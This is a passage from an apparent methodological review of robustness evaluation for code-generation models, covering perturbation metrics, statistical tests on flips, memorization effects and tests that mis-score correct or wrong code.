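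Two people independently checked 100 sampled rewrites and then agreed on a verdict for each. On their three-point scale, the top score required the rewrite to keep all task information and add no relevant claim. The middle score allowed small additions or omissions that did not change the required solution, and the lowest meant that the rewrite had added or removed material information. This scale is better for robustness than ReCode's because it takes the required solution into account.

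A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then applied the same scale to all 403 candidate tasks. It removed 22, all because an earlier step had sorted the original information wrongly, and none because of the rewriting. On the human-checked sample, its accuracy was 0.99 but its macro-F1 was 0.75. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each score and weights all scores equally, however rare. The gap suggests that the model did well on the many good rewrites and less well on the few flawed ones. If almost every rewrite was good, a model that approved everything could reach a high accuracy.

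Even if people find no serious fault in 100 rewrites, the true rate of such faults could still be about 3 percent. However, restyling alone did not significantly change the pass rate for any of the four models that Kim and colleagues tested this way, which is some indirect evidence that few rewrites changed the task.

Model judges are more likely to miss a change of meaning when the text around it has also been rewritten, which matters particularly for fluent rewrites. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) made one change of meaning in each of 80 passages of scientific prose, for instance by altering how often something happens. Four models judged each edit by itself and again after the surrounding text had been rewritten, with the altered sentence kept word for word. They wrongly approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often in the rewritten passages. A short checklist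 of the commitments to compare reduced these false approvals by 24 to 76 points. For a coding prompt, such a checklist might cover the input types, limits, edge cases and return value.

*Chain-of-Code Collapse* (Roh, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to judge its rewritten prompts and reports no human check of the scores. A small Llama model rewrote 100 programming problems in several ways, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored how well each rewrite kept the problem's logic, from 1 to 10. Rewrites that turned the problem into a story scored 8.89, those that moved it to another subject area scored 7.07, and those that added "distracting constraints" scored only 3.82.

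The constraint that the input is a palindrome can change which programs are correct, although Roh and colleagues give it as an example of a logically inert constraint. A programmer told this may write a shorter program that works only for palindromes, which is correct for the new prompt but fails the original tests. The judge's low score is therefore more believable than the label in this case.

Researchers can also test whether doubtful paraphrases drive their results. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a study of mathematical and factual questions, had five people annotate about 1,250 paraphrase pairs. It then repeated its analysis with stricter filters, including one that kept a paraphrase only if several independent models all called it equivalent, and the inconsistencies remained. The same check is easy to run for code. If a robustness drop disappears under a stricter filter,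 bad paraphrases probably caused it.

Researchers can also repair prompts that fail review instead of discarding them. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) used GPT-4 to make descriptions of coding tasks ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. Experts found the intended defect in 93 percent of the results. The researchers edited the rejected descriptions by hand, and the experts accepted all of them on a second review. The same procedure could repair failed paraphrases, whereas discarding them may leave only the tasks that are easy to reword.

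### How altered prompts add up

One altered prompt in ten sounds tolerable, but it matters more when a study gives each task several chances to go wrong. ReCode counts a model as robust on a task only if it solves all the perturbed versions, usually five for each kind of perturbation. If each version has a 10 percent chance of changing the task, and the errors are independent, the share of tasks with at least one altered prompt is

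1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Independence means that an error in one version of a task tells us nothing about the other versions. That is unlikely. If a description contains a word with a misleading synonym, several versions may pick it up, while another description may have no such word. When errors gather in certain tasks, fewer tasks contain one, even though the average stays at 10 percent:

| How the errors are spread | Tasks with at least one altered prompt in five |
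|---|---|
| In a tenth of tasks, all five prompts are altered | 10% |
| In a fifth of tasks, each prompt has a 50% chance | 19% |
| In half of tasks, each prompt has a 20% chance | 34% |
| In every task, each prompt has a 10% chance | 41% |

ReCode's strictest score for descriptions combines ten kinds of perturbation with five versions each. The formula for 50 independent prompts would give 99.5 percent. But back-translation and the two tense changes involve no randomness, so each produces five identical versions. The risk of altering the task also varies by kind, since changing capitals rarely does so and replacing words often can.

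An altered prompt also does not always cause a failure. The worked examples may still show what the author wanted, as they probably do for "chain". The new wording may allow more programs than the old wording did, including the original solution. Or the model may ignore the change and write the same function it would have written without it. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) found signs of this when it hid the function's name and gradually replaced words in the prompt with jargon. The models' explanations of their reasoning changed considerably, but more than half of the explanations that had changed most still came with code that passed the original tests.

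The 41 percent is therefore an estimate of how many tasks have a questionable prompt, and there should be fewer false failures than that. If one in four altered prompts caused a failure and the errors were independent, about 12 percent of tasks (1 − 0.975⁵) would have a false failure, which is still enough to distort a comparison between models. A study that averages over all perturbed prompts is less affected, because if a tenth of them are altered, its pass rate can be off by at most 10 percentage points.

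Researchers could measure the distortion directly by having people read every version of each task in a random sample. Unlike a sample of unrelated pairs, this would show how errors cluster.

### Would anyone write this?

Wang and colleagues also asked five people to rate how natural 300 separate prompts were. Half of the prompts were perturbed, and the order was shuffled. A score of 1 meant natural, 0.5 possible but rare, and 0 not natural. The original prompts averaged 0.92 on both benchmarks. Perturbation lowered the average to 0.75 on HumanEval and 0.80 on MBPP, mainly because of typos and random capitals.

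Rabbi and colleagues had two people rate 300 pairs of original and perturbed prompts in Java, C++ and JavaScript. The perturbed prompts scored higher here, between 0.88 and 0.91, but the originals scored 1.0. Judging the two versions together may have led the raters to treat the original as the standard. The shuffled ratings are more informative because they show that people also find fault with ordinary benchmark prompts.

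Agreement on naturalness was low in both studies. For ReCode's perturbed prompts, Fleiss' kappa was 0.36 for naturalness and 0.52 for meaning. *Say It Another Way* (2025), which had people check paraphrases outside programming, traced most disagreements to whether a sentence sounded realistic. People can point to words that changed the meaning, but they judge naturalness partly by their own habits.

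Naturalness is no easier to judge in code. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies tools that learn to fix bugs from past fixes. The researchers first interviewed four senior developers, three of whom were unsure what "natural" meant for a code change. The researchers used the interviews to write criteria, which ten developers then applied to 1,098 rewrites of 220 buggy Java programs. The rewrites came from 18 kinds of transformation that were supposed to preserve each program's meaning.

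The developers judged 58.8 percent of the rewrites natural and 19.3 percent unnatural, with the rest in between. Rewrites of whole statements had the highest share judged unnatural, at 62.4 percent. Renaming can also produce strange code without changing what the code does. In one example, a multiplication function's parameter `val1` becomes `b5saeqw1`.

Only 52.4 percent of the inputs that exposed a lack of robustness came from natural rewrites. When Le-Cong and colleagues kept only the natural rewrites, the tools' answers changed less often, their performance fell less, and the differences in robustness between tools shifted considerably. Natural rewrites still changed the tools' answers for 8.8 to 29.4 percent of the bugs, sometimes for the better.

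The 52.4 percent figure is less dramatic than it sounds because only 58.8 percent of the rewrites were natural. If every tool faced about the same mix, an unnatural rewrite was only about 1.3 times as likely to expose a problem as a natural one. The unnatural rewrites inflated the failure count mostly because there were so many of them.

Le-Cong and colleagues also tried to replace the raters with a language model. Their metric measures how much harder the code is for the model to predict after the rewrite than before. It uses the original as a baseline because code that was unusual to begin with usually stays unusual. Given one natural and one unnatural rewrite picked at random, the metric ranks them correctly about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is accurate enough to help choose which rewrites people should look at first, but not to replace the raters.

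They argue that tests full of unnatural code mislead researchers about ordinary use and lead them to fix weaknesses that programmers rarely encounter. They would address natural variation before adversarial attacks. Roh and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately build adversarial prompts to test whether a model follows the logic of a problem or relies on familiar phrasing. A strange variable name can work well for this because it removes a clue without changing what the program does, so a model that follows the code should still succeed.

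Much of this disagreement is about how the result will be used. Suppose one rewrite lowers the pass rate by 30 points but appears in one input in a thousand, while another lowers it by 3 points and appears in a third of inputs. In ordinary use, the rare rewrite lowers the average by 0.03 points and the common one by a full point. An attacker who can choose the input would use the rare one. Studies should therefore report natural and unnatural perturbations separately, and base claims about everyday reliability on the natural ones.

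Researchers can also estimate how common a kind of prompt is without asking people for their opinions. Kim and colleagues based their casual style on 718 requests that developers had sent to coding agents. Of these, 87 percent were casual, compared with 6 percent of the benchmark problems. They discarded another 871 requests, most of which came from language models or had extra text added by software tools. Coding agents now routinely receive a good deal of text that no person wrote, so a prompt that looks unnatural to a human rater may still be common.

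## Pass rates before and after a perturbation

If a model passes 60 of 100 tasks before a perturbation and 58 after it, the robustness drop is two percentage points. These totals are possible whether the verdict changed on only two tasks or on 82. A flip is a task whose verdict differs between the original and the perturbed input, in either direction. Counting flips captures the changes that cancel out in the pass rates, and repeated runs show how many flips would have happened without any perturbation.

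### Three metrics for the same outputs

Wang and colleagues designed three metrics for ReCode that use several perturbed versions of each task. If there are N tasks with s perturbed versions each, and the model writes one program per prompt, the metrics are

Robust Pass = A / N

Robust Drop = (pass@1 − Robust Pass) / pass@1

Robust Relative = (L + G) / N

Here pass@1 is the pass rate on the original prompts, and A is the number of tasks on which all s perturbed versions pass. L is the number of losses, tasks where the original passes but at least one perturbed version fails. G is the number of gains, tasks where the original fails but at least one perturbed version passes. Robust Drop is a relative decrease, while the robustness drop is a difference in percentage points.

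Suppose a model attempts ten tasks with five perturbed versions each:

| Task | Original | Perturbed versions passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Pass | 5 of 5 each |
| 4 | Pass | 4 of 5 |
| 5 | Pass | 3 of 5 |
| 6 | Pass | 0 of 5 |
| 7 | Fail | 5 of 5 |
| 8 | Fail | 2 of 5 |
| 9 and 10 | Fail | 0 of 5 each |

The model passes six of the ten originals, so pass@1 is 0.6. It passes all five versions of tasks 1, 2, 3 and 7, so Robust Pass is 0.4 and Robust Drop is (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.6, or 33 percent. Tasks 4, 5 and 6 are losses and tasks 7 and 8 are gains, so Robust Relative is 50 percent. But the model passes 29 of the 50 perturbed prompts, or 58 percent, which is only two points below its pass rate on the originals.

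Robust Pass scores task 4, where one version in five fails, the same as task 6, where every version fails. It also counts task 7 as a pass, although the model failed the original. Wang and colleagues count gains in Robust Relative because a model that solves a task only after a rewording is arguably unstable too.

When the model writes n programs per prompt, they number the programs and call the i-th one robust only if the i-th program for every perturbed version passes. With r such programs for a task, they estimate

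Robust Pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n−r, k) / C(n, k)

This is the usual pass@k formula with r in place of the number of passing programs. The programs are numbered arbitrarily, so shuffling them for one version could change the score slightly. Wang and colleagues found that as k grew, Robust Drop stayed about the same but Robust Relative rose, because more programs per task give more chances for a flip.

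### Scores from 2022

The following scores for CodeGen-16B-mono, one of the strongest public code models at the time, are now mainly of historical interest. They come from HumanEval, with five versions for each kind of perturbation:

| Part of the prompt changed | Original pass@1 | Robust Pass | Robust Drop | Robust Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.305 | 0.128 | 58% | 35% |
| Function name | 0.305 | 0.213 | 30% | 20% |
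| Syntax of the given code | 0.549 | 0.159 | 71% | 47% |
| Format of the given code | 0.549 | 0.354 | 36% | 25% |

The original scores in the last two rows are higher because those prompts already contain the first half of a correct solution. On docstrings, the model went from solving 50 of 164 tasks to solving 21, a net loss of 29. The Robust Relative score corresponds to 58 flips, so up to half of them were gains.

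The most robust model also depends on the metric. Of the nine models that Wang and colleagues tested on HumanEval docstrings, CodeGen-16B-mono had the best Robust Pass, the 2B version of that model had the best Robust Drop (47 percent), and GPT-J had the best Robust Relative (11 percent). GPT-J solved only 20 of the original tasks, so few of its results could change from pass to fail.

A Robust Pass of 0.128 for docstrings means that the model solved 12.8 percent of tasks under all 50 perturbed prompts, not that a reworded prompt succeeds 12.8 percent of the time. Adding prompts can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. When Wang and colleagues varied s from 1 to 10, Robust Drop and Robust Relative grew with s and then began to level off. They recommend s = 5 as a compromise between the computation required and the severity of the test.

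Studies that use different numbers of prompts are therefore hard to compare, and so are rows in the same table. ReCode has ten kinds of perturbation for docstrings but six for function names, which may explain part of the gap between the first two rows. The syntax score also combines six kinds, so the number of kinds doesn't explain why it drops more than the function-name score.

### Flips that cancel out

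In the Copilot study by Mastropaolo and colleagues, the total number of passes went up after rewording. With the original descriptions, Copilot wrote code that passed the tests for 112 of the 892 Java methods. With the researchers' own paraphrases it passed 122, a net gain of 10. The individual verdicts were less stable:

| | Paraphrase passes | Paraphrase fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original passes | 98 | 14 |
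| Original fails | 24 | 756 |

The test result changed for 38 methods, with 14 going from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass. Copilot solved 136 methods with at least one of the two descriptions, and for 28 percent of these, only one description worked. The generated code changed far more often than the test result did. It differed for 408 methods, or 46 percent of the total.

McNemar's test checks whether the flips lean in one direction. It ignores the tasks whose verdict stayed the same, because they give no information about whether the paraphrases helped or hurt. If neither wording were better on average, each flip would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. With b losses and c gains, the test computes

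χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Here χ² is (14 − 24)² / 38, or about 2.63, which gives a p-value of about 0.10. An exact calculation, which treats the flips as 38 tosses of a fair coin, gives about 0.14. The gain of 10 is therefore well within what chance could produce. The test is still more sensitive than an analysis that ignores the pairing. Comparing 112 of 892 with 122 of 892 as if they came from separate sets of methods gives a p-value of about 0.48.

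McNemar's test can give a high p-value even when the wording affects which tasks pass. With 19 losses and 19 gains, χ² would be zero even if the wording caused every flip.

### Flips that would have happened anyway

Random variation between runs, rather than the wording, could also explain all of Copilot's flips. Suppose that, whatever the wording, Copilot always solves 79 of the methods, solves another 76 half the time, and never solves the rest. Requesting every method twice would then produce, on average, 117 passes per round, with 98 in common and 38 flips. The real figures are 112 and 122 passes, which average 117, with 98 in common and 38 flips. Mastropaolo and colleagues ran Copilot once per description, so we can't tell from their counts whether the wording caused all of the flips or none of them. To find out, they would have needed to submit the original descriptions a second time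 and count the flips between the two rounds.

In general, if a model passes a task with probability p on the original and q on the perturbed version, the probability of a flip is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

When the perturbation has no effect, q equals p and the probability of a flip is 2p(1 − p). This is zero for tasks that the model always or never solves, and one half when p is 0.5. Models that solve many tasks only some of the time will therefore show many flips under any perturbation, and also when the tasks are rerun unchanged.

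Worst-case metrics magnify this effect. A model that passes each task 95 percent of the time, whatever the wording, passes all five prompts for a task only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77 percent of the time. Its Robust Drop would be about 19 percent and its Robust Relative about 26 percent, even though the wording has no effect on it. With 50 prompts per task, its Robust Pass would fall to 8 percent. But if a model always solves the same 95 of 100 tasks and never the other five, its Robust Pass stays at 95 percent for any number of prompts. The metric therefore depends on how success is spread over tasks as well as on the perturbation.

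Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their main results by using greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses its most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). The same prompt then gives the same output, so a flip must come from the change to the prompt. The flip may still reveal little about that kind of change, because when two continuations are almost equally likely, any typo or extra space could be enough to switch the model from one to the other. Most people use models with sampling, and a fair baseline in that case is the worst of s runs on the original prompt.

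### How to spend a fixed number of runs

Suppose a researcher can run a model R times on rewritten versions of one task. They could produce R versions and run the model once on each, or produce fewer versions and run the model several times on each to average out its randomness. Mahmud and colleagues prove that using R versions once each is better for estimating the average pass rate.

Let p be the model's probability of success on a version drawn at random. Across versions, p has mean μ and variance σ², so σ² measures how much the versions differ in difficulty. The result of a single run on a version has variance p(1 − p). The average of this variance over all versions, ν, measures the random variation between runs on the same version.

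With K runs on each of N versions, the variance builds up in three steps:

1. The pass rate on one version varies because versions differ and because runs differ. Averaging K runs reduces only the variation between runs, so the variance is σ² + ν/K.
2. Averaging over N independent versions divides this by N, which gives σ²/N + ν/(NK).
3. The total number of runs is R = NK, so N = R/K, and the variance becomes (Kσ² + ν) / R.

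Run-to-run chance contributes ν/R to the variance however the researcher divides the runs among versions. Running each version more than once leaves fewer versions for the same total number of runs, which makes the other term larger. The variance is therefore lowest at K = 1, unless all versions are equally hard, in which case K makes no difference. Using one run per version also introduces no bias, because a single run's expected result is its version's pass rate.

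Suppose a model succeeds 90 percent of the time on half the versions and 50 percent of the time on the others. Then μ = 0.7, σ² = 0.04 and ν = 0.17. With 20 runs:

| Versions | Runs on each | Standard error of the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10 points |
| 4 | 5 | 14 points |
| 1 | 20 | 22 points |

Mahmud and colleagues also show that σ² + ν = μ(1 − μ). With one run per version, the variance is therefore μ(1 − μ)/R, the same as for the share of heads in R tosses of a biased coin. Researchers can then use standard tests for comparing two proportions, without correcting for repeated runs on the same version.

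The drawback is that researchers cannot estimate σ² from one run per version. A model with a 70 percent chance on every version and a model that always solves 70 percent of the versions produce the same kind of data. Two runs per version would distinguish them, because the chance that both pass is μ² + σ². In the example above, this is 0.53, compared with 0.49 if all versions were equally hard. Researchers who want to know which rewrites cause failures therefore need to repeat some runs.

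Even with an efficient design, a bound that holds at any sample size would put a margin of error of 7 to 8 points on Mahmud and colleagues' average drops, the largest of which was 6.7 points. Their significant results therefore depend on bootstrap intervals, which they calculate by resampling the runs. These intervals are only approximate with 20 runs per condition.

### Several programming languages

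Rabbi and colleagues extended ReCode's perturbations to Java, C++ and JavaScript and applied them to six models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. Performance fell in all three languages. Java was the most robust and C++ the least, and larger models were not reliably more robust than smaller ones. The steepest Robust Drop they mention is 90 percent, for InCoder-1B on Java docstrings. This drop occurred in the most robust language, which shows how unstable a relative loss can be for a weak model. A model that solves ten tasks before a perturbation and only one of them after it has a Robust Drop of 90 percent, even though it lost only nine tasks.

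Rabbi and colleagues describe their approach as greedy, but they sampled at a temperature of 0.2, which lets the model depart from its most likely output. Their worst-of-five result therefore includes some random variation between runs. When a perturbation such as back-translation produced five identical prompts, Robust Pass measures whether the model can repeat its success on the same prompt. The outputs from those identical prompts could provide the missing baseline, since any disagreement among them must come from chance.

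The paper also reports a milder score that requires only three passes out of five. On this score, some Java results improved slightly after changes to the docstring or function name. The changes may have improved the prompts, but the three-out-of-five rule also shifts scores by itself. A model with a 70 percent chance of passing a task on each run passes at least three of five runs 84 percent of the time, while a model with a 30 percent chance does so 16 percent of the time. The rule raises the score on tasks the model usually solves and lowers it on tasks it usually fails, so the results can't be compared with a pass rate from single runs.

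In a further experiment, Magicoder, one of the models, repaired the perturbed docstrings before writing code. This helped only slightly with simple perturbations and sometimes made results worse when the perturbation had changed the words themselves.

### Program repair

In *HEJ-Robust*, Rabbi and Yang (2026) tested five models that other researchers had trained specifically to fix bugs. The models belong to two older families, PLBART and CodeT5, so the results provide little evidence about current general-purpose models. The benchmark applies eight kinds of rewrite to 164 short Java programs, each with one deliberate bug, to produce 1,450 variants. Each model proposed ten patches per bug, and a bug counted as fixed if any of them passed the tests.

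Renaming one local variable had by far the largest effect. The published scores cannot be plain shares of bugs, because the table for seven bugs includes a score of 12.5 percent, which would be less than one bug. They do match x / (N + x), where x is a whole number of fixed bugs and N is the number of bugs, which suggests an error in the denominator. Under that reading, the results for the 100 bugs with a renamed variable are:

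| Model | Fixed in the original | Fixed after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| PLBART base | 17 | 7 |
| PLBART large | 28 | 11 |
| CodeT5 small | 24 | 9 |
| CodeT5 base | 33 | 14 |
| CodeT5 large | 31 | 13 |

The relative losses are then 58 to 63 percent, instead of the published 50 to 57 percent. Rabbi and Yang do not report flips, but the maximum number can be calculated from the totals. PLBART large fixed 28 bugs before renaming and 11 after. Even if none of the 11 were among the 28, there would be 39 flips and χ² would be 17² / 39, or about 7.4. The same calculation gives at least 6.8 for the three CodeT5 models, so p is below 0.01 for all four models. For PLBART base it gives 4.2, which is borderline. Most of the losses are therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

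Rabbi and Yang suggest that the models depend on variable names learned in training. But renaming a parameter, with new names chosen the same way, changed the published scores by less than 6 percent in either direction. Renaming the method also had little effect, so a general sensitivity to names cannot be the whole explanation.

Inserting a `try` block had the next largest effect, lowering the scores by 10 to 43 percent. The paper's example catches and ignores every exception, which can change a program's behavior, so part of that drop may reflect a changed task.

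### Predicting what a program returns

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, gave 14 models small Python functions from a benchmark called CRUXEval and asked what each function would return for a given input. Running the function gives the correct answer, so this task does not depend on unit tests. The researchers rewrote the functions in four ways, such as swapping operands or replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop. Separately, they replaced the variable names with common names from 50 popular Python projects. The new names were ordinary words for a programmer but unlikely to fit the function. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for six of the models, with an asterisk where McNemar's test gave a p-value below 0.001:

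| Model | Original | Rewritten | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 42.6 | 43.0 | 40.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled 7B | 62.6 | 60.3 | 61.5 |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.6 | 57.9* | 66.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2 | 87.9* | 93.9* |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 76.4* | 75.8* |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 95.8* | 98.4 |

Spiess and colleagues conclude that most models are robust to these changes. Most of the drops are small enough to fit that conclusion, but pass rates changed significantly (p < 0.05) for six of the 14 models after rewriting and for six after renaming. GPT-5.2, a leading model when it came out in December 2025, lost about 23 points in both conditions. Gemini 3 Pro had the same original score and lost at most 3.4 points.

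Spiess and colleagues also gave the models ten new inputs for each of 684 programs, without changing the functions. This is a different kind of test, because a new input usually has a new correct answer. GPT-5.2 predicted 79.6 percent of the new outputs correctly, but its worst-case score, the share of programs for which it got all ten right, was only 56 percent. If its errors had been spread evenly and independently across the programs, that score would have been about 10 percent (0.796¹⁰), so the errors were concentrated in certain programs.

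### When the model remembers the original

GPT-5.2's pass rate fell to roughly the same level after each change: 76.4 percent after rewriting, 75.8 percent after renaming and 79.6 percent on new inputs. It also fell to 76.2 percent when Spiess and colleagues changed only the instructions, telling the model to keep track of types and possible errors and giving it a different worked example. With these instructions, the pass rate on new inputs was 76.0 percent, almost the same as on the original inputs. Researchers who had used only the new instructions would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was robust to new inputs. The new instructions changed the pass rates of GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro by less than half a point.

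The unusual result is therefore the 99 percent on the published version of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 may have memorized the benchmark, so that any change to the text removed its advantage. Spiess and colleagues did not test this. They suggest that GPT-5 Nano may have fitted its training data less closely and so generalizes better. They traced about four percentage points of the drop under the new instructions to GPT-5.2 wrongly predicting errors, and could not explain the rest.

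If memorization inflated the original score, the robustness drop mostly reflects that inflation, and the perturbed score may be the better estimate of how the model would do on a new problem.

De Koning, Asgari and colleagues looked for this effect in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) by comparing an old benchmark with a newer one. Defects4J contains 854 bugs from well-known Java projects, and the bugs and their fixes have been public for years. GitBug-Java contains 199 bugs from 2023, close to the end of the training data for the three models compared on it. Each model received ten prompts for the original bug and ten for a rewritten version. The rewrites were ones that people had rated as natural in earlier work. A prompt succeeded if at least one of the resulting patches passed the tests.

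| Benchmark and model | Bugs | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.3% | 72.4% |
| Defects4J, GPT-4o | 349 | 65.9% | 61.9% |
| Defects4J, Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.1% | 19.1% |
| Defects4J, StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 13.9% | 6.1% |
| GitBug-Java, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| GitBug-Java, GPT-4o | 17 | 50.6% | 52.4% |
| GitBug-Java, GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 55.3% | 46.7% |

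All seven models did significantly worse on the rewritten Defects4J bugs. On GitBug-Java, two of the three models tested showed no drop, and the third's drop was not significant. Memorization would produce this pattern, but 15 to 37 GitBug-Java bugs are too few to rule out a drop as large as the one on Defects4J.

The researchers also measured how familiar each model was with the original code. For a token xᵢ, the negative log-likelihood is

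NLL = −log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

A low average over a file means the model predicts the text easily, perhaps because the text was in its training data. The calculation needs the model's internal probabilities, so De Koning and colleagues could do it only for the four open models. In all four, the average drop was largest for the most familiar fifth of the bugs. Within the more familiar half, the correlation between familiarity and the size of the drop ranged from 0.17 to 0.40, and for StarCoder2 it was not significant. For three of the models, the drop grew again on the least familiar code, which memorization cannot explain. The models' predictions may be less certain on that code.

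Some of the drop comes from how De Koning and colleagues chose the bugs. For each model, they kept only the bugs it had solved at least once in the ten original attempts. Suppose a model has a 6 percent chance of solving any bug, original or rewritten. It has a 46 percent chance of solving a given bug at least once in ten attempts, so its original success rate on the selected bugs will appear to be 0.06 / 0.46, or 13 percent. Its success rate on the rewritten versions will still be 6 percent. StarCoder2's actual figures were 13.9 and 6.1 percent, so selection alone could account for nearly all of its drop.

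With ten attempts, the expected size of this bias is at most ten points, and it approaches ten only if the model's chance of success on nearly every bug is close to zero. Llama's drop of 16 points is therefore too large for selection to explain. The smaller drops of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o are harder to judge, though the same selection produced no drop for them on GitBug-Java. Choosing the bugs with one set of runs and measuring the original success rate with another would remove the bias.

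Repeated runs on one version allow strong claims about individual bugs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed a bug in the Jsoup project in all ten original attempts and in none of the ten after the rewrite. If the rewrite had made no difference, a split that extreme would occur about once in 90,000 comparisons, so it would be unlikely to appear even among 409 bugs. Assuming the rewrite preserved the task, it clearly made this bug harder for the model.

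One rewritten version per bug can't show whether Claude remembered the original or couldn't handle the new form. With many versions, memorization should make the original's score stand out while the rewritten versions score about the same. If Claude is sensitive to how the code looks, scores should also differ among the rewritten versions. That variation is the σ² in Mahmud and colleagues' formula, so measuring it takes at least two runs on each version.

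## When passing the tests and being correct come apart

Two methods that GitHub Copilot wrote for chemistry software in the study by Mastropaolo and colleagues pass their project's tests, although neither looks much like the developers' code. They show that textual similarity, test results and actual behavior can lead to different judgments of the same code.

The first method removes a listener, an object that the program notifies of changes, from a list. In simplified form, the two versions are:

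```java
// Developers
if (listeners.contains(item)) {
    listeners.remove(item);
}

// Copilot
listeners.remove(item);
```

In Java, removing an item that isn't in the list does nothing, so the two versions behave the same.

The second method shifts the positions of a molecule's atoms. The developers' version subtracts the smallest x and y from the atoms' two-dimensional positions, so that the coordinates start at zero. Copilot's version also shifts any three-dimensional positions, which the original leaves unchanged, but the tests don't detect the difference.

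CodeBLEU scores a program from 0 to 1 by how closely its tokens, structure and data flow match those of a reference program. The first method scores only 0.45, and the second would need 165 token edits to become the original. A similarity-based judge would reject both, including the one that is equivalent.

The same problem appears across the whole study. Methods that passed their tests had a median CodeBLEU of about 0.80, compared with about 0.40 for those that failed. But a quarter of the passing methods scored below 0.50, and a quarter of the failing ones scored above about 0.60. Copilot failed on about 650 methods and passed on only 112, so about 160 failing methods scored above that level. Even if every passing method did too, most of the methods above it would be failures. Similarity scores can measure how much an output changed after a perturbation, but not whether it is still correct.

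### How wrong code passes

Wrong code can pass its tests if no test uses an input that triggers the error, or if one does but doesn't check the affected result. This can happen even with high coverage, when the tests run most of the code. In the Copilot study, the tests ran an average of 96 percent of the statements in the developers' methods. But that figure doesn't include the lines that move three-dimensional positions, because they exist only in Copilot's version.

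Program repair researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the tests. De Koning and colleagues note that some plausible patches just delete the faulty code or return a fixed value that the tests expect. They call a patch correct only if it is equivalent to the developers' own fix. This definition is strict, because a problem can have more than one acceptable fix.

EvalPlus, from 2023, was an early attempt to strengthen inadequate tests. It used ChatGPT to write extra inputs for HumanEval, altered those inputs to produce many more, and took the expected outputs from a reference solution. Rabbi and colleagues translated the tests into three other languages. In their example of what the tests catch, a C++ function correctly returns 144 for the 12th Fibonacci number but runs out of time on the 90th because it calls itself twice at almost every step. The formula is right, so the code is wrong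 only if the task implies a reasonable speed.

Rabbi and colleagues scored the same outputs with both the thin and the stronger tests. They conclude that the stronger tests expose more failures but leave the robustness drop about the same. One exception is CodeGen-2B in C++. Its original pass rate was 12 percent with either set of tests, but its Robust Drop after docstring changes was 43 percent with the thin tests and 57 percent with the stronger ones. That gap is only about three tasks out of 164. For the two strongest models, the stronger tests lowered the original pass rate by exactly two percentage points in every language. Those figures deserve some caution, because separately translated tests would be unlikely to have such a uniform effect.

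False passes also occur in whole repositories. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies related to this problem. In one of them, PatchDiff, researchers ran all of the developers' tests on 877 patches that three systems had written for SWE-bench Verified and that had passed the benchmark's tests. Of these, 68 failed.

The harness, the program that runs the tests and reads their results, can also cause wrong verdicts. UTBoost, another of the reviewed studies, corrected how the harness read the test logs, which changed the verdict on 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified. An older benchmark included bugs in the PHP interpreter, and its setup let the patched interpreter affect whether its own tests were judged to pass.

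### How correct code fails

SWE-bench takes its tests from the change that originally fixed each problem. The developers wrote most of those tests to confirm that their own fix worked, so the tests may check for details that are missing from the task description.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python web framework. The task is to stop a date field from crashing when someone submits a very large year. The test requires the code to return exactly the text "0-0-0". Returning the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, also stops the crash but fails the test.

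OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two more cases. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the task, so a solution that uses any other name fails before the tests check what it does. In the other, the original developers fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

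A perturbation can create false fails. Rabbi and colleagues' benchmark changes the name `greatestCommonDivisor` to `grewtestCommonDivisor` in one of its prompts. If a harness still called the old name, the pass rate would drop to zero even if the model's code was correct. If the harness called the new name, a correct solution could still fail, because a model that writes out the whole function might fix the spelling. Researchers can catch the first mistake by renaming the function in the reference solution and running it through the harness before they test any model.

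In the failure that Rabbi and colleagues show for this prompt, the generated code was actually wrong. CodeGen-6B wrote Euclid's algorithm, the standard method, when given the original name. When the name was misspelled, it wrote a loop that keeps subtracting the second number from the first and then returns the second number. For 25 and 15 it returns 15, although an example in the prompt gives the answer as 5.

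When tests check details that the task doesn't state, harmless variation in a model's answers can also look like a drop in robustness. Suppose a model writes a fix that returns "0-0-0" for the original Django task and one that returns the submitted values for a paraphrase. Both fixes stop the crash, but the study would record a drop because only the first passes the tests.

Test results are especially likely to differ from correctness if the model has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly mention. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. A perturbation that made the task harder to recognize could remove this advantage without making the model's code less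 correct.

### Audits of SWE-bench

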